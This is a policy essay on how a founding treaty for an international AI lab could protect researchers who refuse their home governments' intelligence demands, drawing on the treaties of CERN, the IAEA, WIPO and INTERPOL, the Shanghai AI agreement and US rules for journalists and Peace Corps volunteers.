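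Hiring on merit will not screen out an excellent researcher who is willing to spy for her government. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), a paper on what AI companies should disclose about the models they use internally, concludes that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate the danger from foreign agents, because they are hard to detect. If such a researcher passed a model's weights to her government, the lab could dismiss her and the host state could prosecute her, but her government would already have the model.

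## What could a founding treaty do to make refusal safer?

A founding treaty can help a researcher who would rather refuse to spy for her government, though it cannot stop one who wants to. The treaties that set up earlier organizations mostly repeat Article 100 of the UN Charter and leave other protections for later. A joint AI lab could improve on them fairly easily by hiring staff directly and promising them work and a place to live if they refuse. Terms requiring governments to restrain their own intelligence agencies would also be useful, but much harder to negotiate.

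### What earlier treaties promise

The treaties that founded CERN (1953), the International Atomic Energy Agency (1956) and the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO, 1967) all contain both halves of Article 100. Article 9 of WIPO's convention is typical and follows the Charter almost word for word. Governments have accepted this wording for decades, so a lab should have little trouble getting them to agree to it.

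The lab should also copy a rule in the atomic energy agency's statute that forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information they learn through their work. The UN puts the equivalent duty in its staff regulations. The duty carries more weight in a treaty, because a member state that asks its national for the lab's secrets is then asking her to break a rule the state itself ratified.

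CERN is a weaker model than the phrase "CERN for AI" suggests. Its convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results or make them generally available. A government therefore has little reason to recruit a CERN physicist for her knowledge of the experiments, and CERN's history offers little evidence of how well its staff clause would protect a secret.

All three treaties leave the details of immunity to separate agreements. WIPO had to negotiate one with Switzerland, its host, but its convention makes agreements with other members optional. Such agreements can take decades. INTERPOL, founded in 1923, relied on case-by-case deals with individual states until its members adopted a general agreement in November 2025, according to its *Privileges and Immunities*. China had detained INTERPOL's president seven years earlier. A lab should put the immunities in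 the founding treaty, while every government still wants something from the negotiation.

Britain, Italy and Japan did this in the treaty for the organization that runs their joint fighter aircraft programme, extracts of which appeared in Japan's official gazette in July 2024. The programme resembles an AI lab more closely than CERN does, because its product is secret. But the treaty also provides for "the flow of necessary and targeted personal data" between the organization and the three governments. A lab would need a narrower clause, because its personnel files would contain relatives' addresses and perhaps details of debts, which an intelligence officer could use to choose whom to approach.

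### The Shanghai agreement

The newest treaty organization for AI is the World AI Cooperation Organization. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that representatives of 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and that the agreement describes it as an independent intergovernmental organization with headquarters in the city. By 9 November the ministry counted 38 founding members, according to the Chinese business news service Yicai.

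The agreement does not appear to be in force as of early December 2026. It needs three ratifications under Article 15. China's legislature approved it on 6 November, and the ministry said China was the first state to do so. Russia's government accepted it in a decree published on 18 November and told its foreign ministry to notify China, according to the Russian news agency Sputnik. If acceptance counts as ratification, as it usually does, the agreement needs one more, and no third ratification appears to be public.

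Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has described the agreement's main articles. The organization's only organs are a council of member states and a secretariat, and its work is limited to civilian AI, with tasks such as aligning technical standards, helping states build their AI capacity and encouraging open-source work. Magliveras mentions no rule against taking instructions, no promise by members not to influence the staff and no immunities. But the account mainly covers functions, voting and money and omits several articles, so it is only weak evidence that the agreement lacks such clauses. The agreement does commit the organization to the purposes of the UN Charter, but staff independence is not one of them, and a general reference to those purposes would not make Article 100 of the Charter apply.

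If the agreement has no such clauses, the council could still put a no-instructions rule in the staff regulations, but it could not use those regulations to impose the matching duty on governments. The first few members could heavily influence the regulations. The quorum is two-thirds of the members, and if the council cannot reach consensus, it decides by two-thirds of those present and voting. With three members, two could meet and adopt rules that later members would inherit.

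For now the risk to staff is modest, since an organization that aligns standards has few secrets worth stealing. But the council can create subsidiary bodies, and Article 9 lets the organization earn revenue from cooperative projects. If members used these powers to build a shared laboratory in Shanghai, its Chinese researchers would work in their home state, where its intelligence agencies could question them at any time. Article 9 also permits contributions from companies and individuals, with the council's approval. A researcher whose post depended on one company's money would also have a reason to please that company, so the staff rules should forbid instructions from donors as well as governments.

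### Hiring researchers directly

If the lab employed a researcher directly for five years, her government could no longer recall her early or block an extension. But it would still have influence over her next job unless she gave up the job she held before joining the lab.

With direct hiring, the lab would therefore lose some good candidates, particularly senior scientists who have laboratories and students at home. It could offer an extra year's salary at the end of the contract, so that researchers with no job to return to would have time to find one. It would also have to pay more than a government institute does, but an AI lab would need to do that anyway.

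A determined government could get around direct hiring by refusing passports to anyone who had not promised to cooperate, or by demanding part of their salary, as China did with its verbatim reporters. The treaty should therefore oblige members to let their nationals apply for and keep posts without permission, and forbid governments to take any of their pay except ordinary tax. Members could still put private pressure on applicants, but they could no longer control them openly by law, as Italy did in 1927.

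Some secondments would probably continue, because some researchers will not come any other way. The treaty could fix the terms of these secondments in advance: a set period that the home employer cannot shorten, a salary paid only by the lab, and a right to return to a post of equal rank. It should also let the lab offer the researcher a direct contract at any time. Under the tribunals' test for secondment, these terms would limit what the government could later ask the lab to do.

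### Immunity for the refusal itself

The Mazilu opinion supports immunity against the home state, but no court has decided whether refusing an intelligence demand counts as an official act. A treaty could settle this with one sentence stating that a staff member acts in her official capacity when she refuses to disclose the organization's information or to report on her colleagues. It should apply wherever and whenever the request comes, including over dinner and after she has left the lab. Without it, a prosecutor could call the refusal private. Immunity agreements do not protect private conduct, and INTERPOL's expressly excludes it.

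A treaty can prohibit all reservations, but that might keep out states that want to tax their nationals or call them up for military service. The International Criminal Court's agreement on privileges and immunities instead lets states declare that their own nationals will receive only a reduced set of protections, which must still include immunity from arrest and from legal process for official acts. A lab could adopt the same minimum and add that no member state may treat help for an intelligence service as "national service".

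Under this provision, governments would give up very little in ordinary cases, since the director would still have to waive immunity for real crimes. But it would protect the researcher only against legal process. Her institute could still give her job to someone else, and the police could accuse her of misusing a grant, as the Chinese authorities accused Meng Hongwei of bribery. To make a pretext harder to use, the treaty could require any member state that detains one of the lab's staff to tell the lab within a day and let its representatives visit her. The lab could then judge whether the charge was a punishment for her work. That right would not have freed Meng, but his organization could have demanded notice of his detention and a visit.

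### Protecting the weights

The treaty should name model weights as inviolable property of the lab, along with partly trained versions, source code, training records and unpublished test results. Otherwise, lawyers could argue for years over whether weights count as "documents" or "archives". Protection should apply to every copy, whoever stores it. Members should promise not to order a cloud company to hand over a copy, and not to forbid the company from telling the lab about such an order.

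That last promise matters more than the definition, because an order to a supplier bypasses the lab's staff. If an engineer at the lab receives the order herself, express protection for the weights gives her a much stronger argument than the 1946 Convention's general wording.

The main drawback is that members would also lose some legitimate access. A host state might reasonably worry about a model that could help someone build a weapon, and its regulators would want to examine it. The treaty could let them test the model on the lab's premises, provided that the other members were informed and no copy left the building. A state that wanted the weights could still hack the lab, or rely on a supplier in a country that had not joined. Encryption with keys that only the lab holds would reduce both dangers.

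### A safe way to report an approach

A Chinese researcher who reports an approach from her country's intelligence services may commit a serious offence at home. A duty to report in the staff rules would therefore make her position worse unless members agreed to change the effect of their secrecy laws. The treaty should provide that reporting an approach to the lab is never an unlawful disclosure, whatever the domestic law on state secrets or secret orders.

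Intelligence agencies would probably resist this more than any other term. A report could reveal an officer's identity and what the government does not know, and its readers might include nationals of a rival state. The lab could make the proposal more acceptable by having the researcher report only the date, the kind of information wanted and whether someone had told her to keep quiet. A small office would receive the report, and its staff could not pass details to any government, including the host's.

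An officer could still evade the rule by never making a recognizable approach. A former supervisor who asks friendly questions for six months may leave the researcher unsure whether she has anything to report. She may also doubt that a court at home would honour the treaty. The lab should also let anyone give up access to sensitive files without explaining why, and rotate access regularly so that one more withdrawal attracts little attention.

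### Journalists and Peace Corps volunteers

Members could go further and pledge not to use the lab's staff for intelligence at all. The United States already has similar rules for two groups of its own people.

In 1976 a Senate inquiry, the Church Committee, found that about 50 American journalists or media employees had secret relationships with the CIA. The agency's director, George H. W. Bush, had just announced that it would no longer enter paid or contractual relationships with accredited correspondents of American news organizations. Twenty years later Congress put a similar policy into law, barring intelligence agencies from using a correspondent of a US news organization as an agent or asset to collect intelligence.

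The law has large gaps. The President or the head of the intelligence agencies can waive it in writing for an "overriding national security interest" if the relevant committees of Congress are told. It does not protect a reporter for a French newspaper. It also allows anyone to cooperate voluntarily if they know they are helping an intelligence agency. A lab that copied this exception would leave its researchers exposed to coercion, because an officer who had hinted at trouble for a researcher's parents could still call her answers voluntary.

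The Peace Corps, which sends American volunteers to work abroad, has stricter rules. It permanently rejects anyone who has worked for the CIA and excludes former employees of other intelligence agencies for years. The CIA does not use serving volunteers and waits several years before it hires former ones. These limits protect volunteers partly by making it harder for a suspicious foreign government to credibly call them spies. A lab could likewise refuse applicants who recently worked in intelligence, and member states could agree not to hire its former staff into intelligence work for, say, five years. The lab would lose some good security engineers under these rules.

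The rules have failed at least once. In February 2008 ABC News reported that a security officer at the US embassy in Bolivia had asked newly arrived Peace Corps volunteers to report any Cubans or Venezuelans they met. A Peace Corps official interrupted to say they did not have to, and later complained to the embassy. The officer had made a similar request to an American Fulbright scholar, who refused and told reporters. The State Department acknowledged that such requests violated its policy.

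The officer still asked, but the policy gave the official from the Peace Corps grounds to contradict him in front of everyone. It also left the government with no good defence once the story became public. A researcher at a joint lab would want the same advantages, but her case would be harder because intelligence officers normally take care to approach people alone, whereas the volunteers were in a group with a supportive manager present.

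A pledge for the lab should close the American loopholes. It should forbid member states to ask staff for information about the lab or their colleagues, to pay or threaten staff to get it, or to accept it when staff offer it. It should cover former staff and requests made through relatives or employers, and allow no waiver. Governments would need one exception, since a state must be able to question a national it suspects of spying for someone else. They could abuse that exception by labelling every interview counterintelligence, so the treaty should require them to notify the lab's director before questioning a serving staff member. A government that suspected the director too would have to notify the board's chair instead.

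### Changing the law at home

An intelligence officer is more likely to know his country's statutes than the lab's treaty, and a judge at home may feel bound to apply the statute first. The most reliable protection would therefore be a domestic law exempting the lab's staff from any duty to help intelligence agencies on matters connected to the lab.

An exemption from home-state intelligence laws would be easy to draft. Congress could exempt international laboratories from Section 702 by adding a line to the section's existing exceptions. In China, the standing committee that adopted the National Intelligence Law also ratifies treaties. Its decision on the World AI Cooperation Organization, published by the National People's Congress, is a single sentence approving the agreement, with no reservation but also no change to domestic law. At the same meeting, the committee amended 15 laws in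 one decision, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), so it could ratify a lab's treaty and amend the intelligence law at a single meeting if the leadership wanted it to.

Such an exemption would be much harder politically. Members of Congress would have to explain why a laboratory with foreign researchers deserved protection that American companies lack. China's leaders would have to accept publicly that some citizens have no obligations to the intelligence agencies for part of their lives. A lab could improve the odds by delaying each state's membership, or at least its access to new models, until the exemption is in force, so that states that acted quickly would get the models first.

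A government could evade its own exemption through another statute, a secret regulation or a later repeal. The exemption should therefore apply despite any other law, and should provide that a later law overrides it only if that law mentions the lab by name. A legislature could still remove the exemption, but the other member states would see it, and the lab could warn its staff before they next went home.

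### Disputes and withdrawal

Under the founding treaties of CERN and the International Atomic Energy Agency, disputes go to the International Court of Justice unless the states involved agree on another method. WIPO's convention has no article on disputes. China has repeatedly excluded the court's jurisdiction in treaties on immunities, so a lab that wanted China as a member would probably need arbitration, with an outside authority to appoint arbitrators if one side refuses to take part. The arbitrators should be able to issue an urgent order within days, because an opinion can take two years and a researcher may be in detention during that time.

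A ruling would have more effect if the lab could act on it without the losing state's help. The treaty could provide that a member found in breach loses access to new models, its right to nominate secondees, or its vote on staff matters until it remedies the breach. Only the arbitrators should decide whether a breach has occurred, because the accused government could block the finding in a council that works by consensus.

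Powerful members might reject such penalties, and the lab would be reluctant to impose them on a state that paid a third of its budget. A member could also leave. The Shanghai agreement lets a state withdraw with at least a year's notice, but, as Magliveras notes, withdrawal does not cancel obligations that have already arisen. A lab's treaty should specify that a withdrawing state's promises continue to protect everyone hired while that state was a member, for at least ten years. Otherwise a government could place its nationals at the lab, withdraw, and then start asking them for help.

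### After she refuses

A researcher who refuses to help her home state's intelligence service may be unable to go home for years, and her legal rights will do little to protect her if her contract and residence permit are both about to expire. Before the service approaches her, she needs to know what the lab will do for her if she refuses.

The lab should guarantee her a job on her existing salary for at least three years after a refusal, even if her secondment ends. This matches the three years' pay that the UN tribunal set as the alternative to reinstating each of the Chinese reporters. The lab could also give its staff full pension rights from the first day, keep the money outside their home states, and compensate them for anything a government takes from their pensions at home. The UN's pension fund, by contrast, normally pays a retirement benefit only to people with at least five years'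 service, which is longer than many secondments.

The total cost would be small for an AI lab. If a lab has 500 staff, and five of them a year need three years' pay at $300,000 a year plus $100,000 each to move their families, it would pay $5 million a year. A lab training large models could spend that on computing in an afternoon or two. To stay in the host country, some people might falsely claim that an intelligence officer had approached them. A panel could check whether each claim is plausible, but it should not demand proof, since an intelligence officer would have taken care not to leave any.

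A government that can stop a researcher's parents from travelling will do it as soon as she refuses, and money may not get them out after that. The lab therefore has to offer to relocate them when it hires her. Most employers would cover a spouse and children but not parents, who are often the relatives under most pressure. The lab should include parents and make the offer to everyone it hires, so that accepting it does not mark her as someone who plans to defect. Many parents will still prefer to stay, and the lab can do very little for them.

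The lab can employ a researcher, pay her and provide a pension without the host state's consent. It can also hire lawyers, withdraw her access to the weights and accept the jurisdiction of an administrative tribunal. It can join other institutions' arrangements too. For example, a body being set up to advise states in investment disputes aims to become a "related organization" of the UN, according to UNCITRAL's *Advisory Centre as a related organization of the United Nations* (2025). The International Atomic Energy Agency has a similar relationship with the UN, and its officials can travel on UN papers. Such papers would help a researcher whose government refused to renew her passport, although they would not give her the right to live anywhere.

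Only the host state can give an employee who refuses her government's demands the right to stay in the country. It also controls her spouse's work permit, her parents' visas, her police protection, and her extradition if her government charges her with a crime. The lab should get these commitments in the headquarters agreement before it chooses a site, while several countries may still be competing to host it. The residence permit should last for at least five years after her contract ends and should not depend on asylum, since an asylum claim could expose her relatives to further punishment. Host governments may object that they would be admitting possible spies. They can screen applicants, but the agreement should bar them from demanding information about her home state in return for the permit, because she would then face the same kind of demand she had just refused.

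None of this would help a researcher whose home state hosts the lab. The lab could offer her a post in another country if it had a second site there and her government let her leave.

### Does a pledge matter if nobody can verify it?

Of all these terms, the pledge not to use staff for intelligence is the easiest to break without detection. It is harder to verify than a limit on missiles, because inspectors cannot monitor every private conversation. Governments also have a reason to break it, since cheating would tell them more about the lab's work than the lab reports to everybody. The 1972 convention banning biological weapons is a discouraging precedent. It has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme for well over a decade after joining.

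The pledge could still influence a cautious intelligence officer's decision. Let *q* be the chance that the researcher complies with a request, *V* the value of what she would provide, *r* the chance that the request becomes known and *D* the damage to the government if it does. The officer should ask only if *qV* is greater than *rD*. With *q* at 50 per cent and *r* at 10 per cent, the value of the information must exceed a fifth of the damage from exposure. Now suppose that a clear right to refuse halves *q*, and that safe reporting raises *r* to 50 per cent. The threshold rises tenfold, to twice the damage from exposure. These figures are invented, but they show that the pledge could deter some requests even though nobody can verify compliance, provided that the lab protects people who report.

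The argument is much weaker for model weights. A complete copy of a leading model might be worth more to a government than avoiding embarrassment, and a large state may not be very embarrassed. The United States suffered little visible penalty when WikiLeaks published US instructions to collect UN officials' passwords. Automatic suspension from the lab would increase the penalty for being exposed, but the weights need technical protection whatever the treaty contains.

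The pledge would probably help most against casual requests, such as the former supervisor's questions over lunch. The information is worth less in these cases, and the person asking may be a scientist or civil servant who does not want to break a treaty. The researcher can reply that their own government has forbidden the question, without accusing the supervisor of anything, and the supervisor can tell his superiors that he was not allowed to ask.
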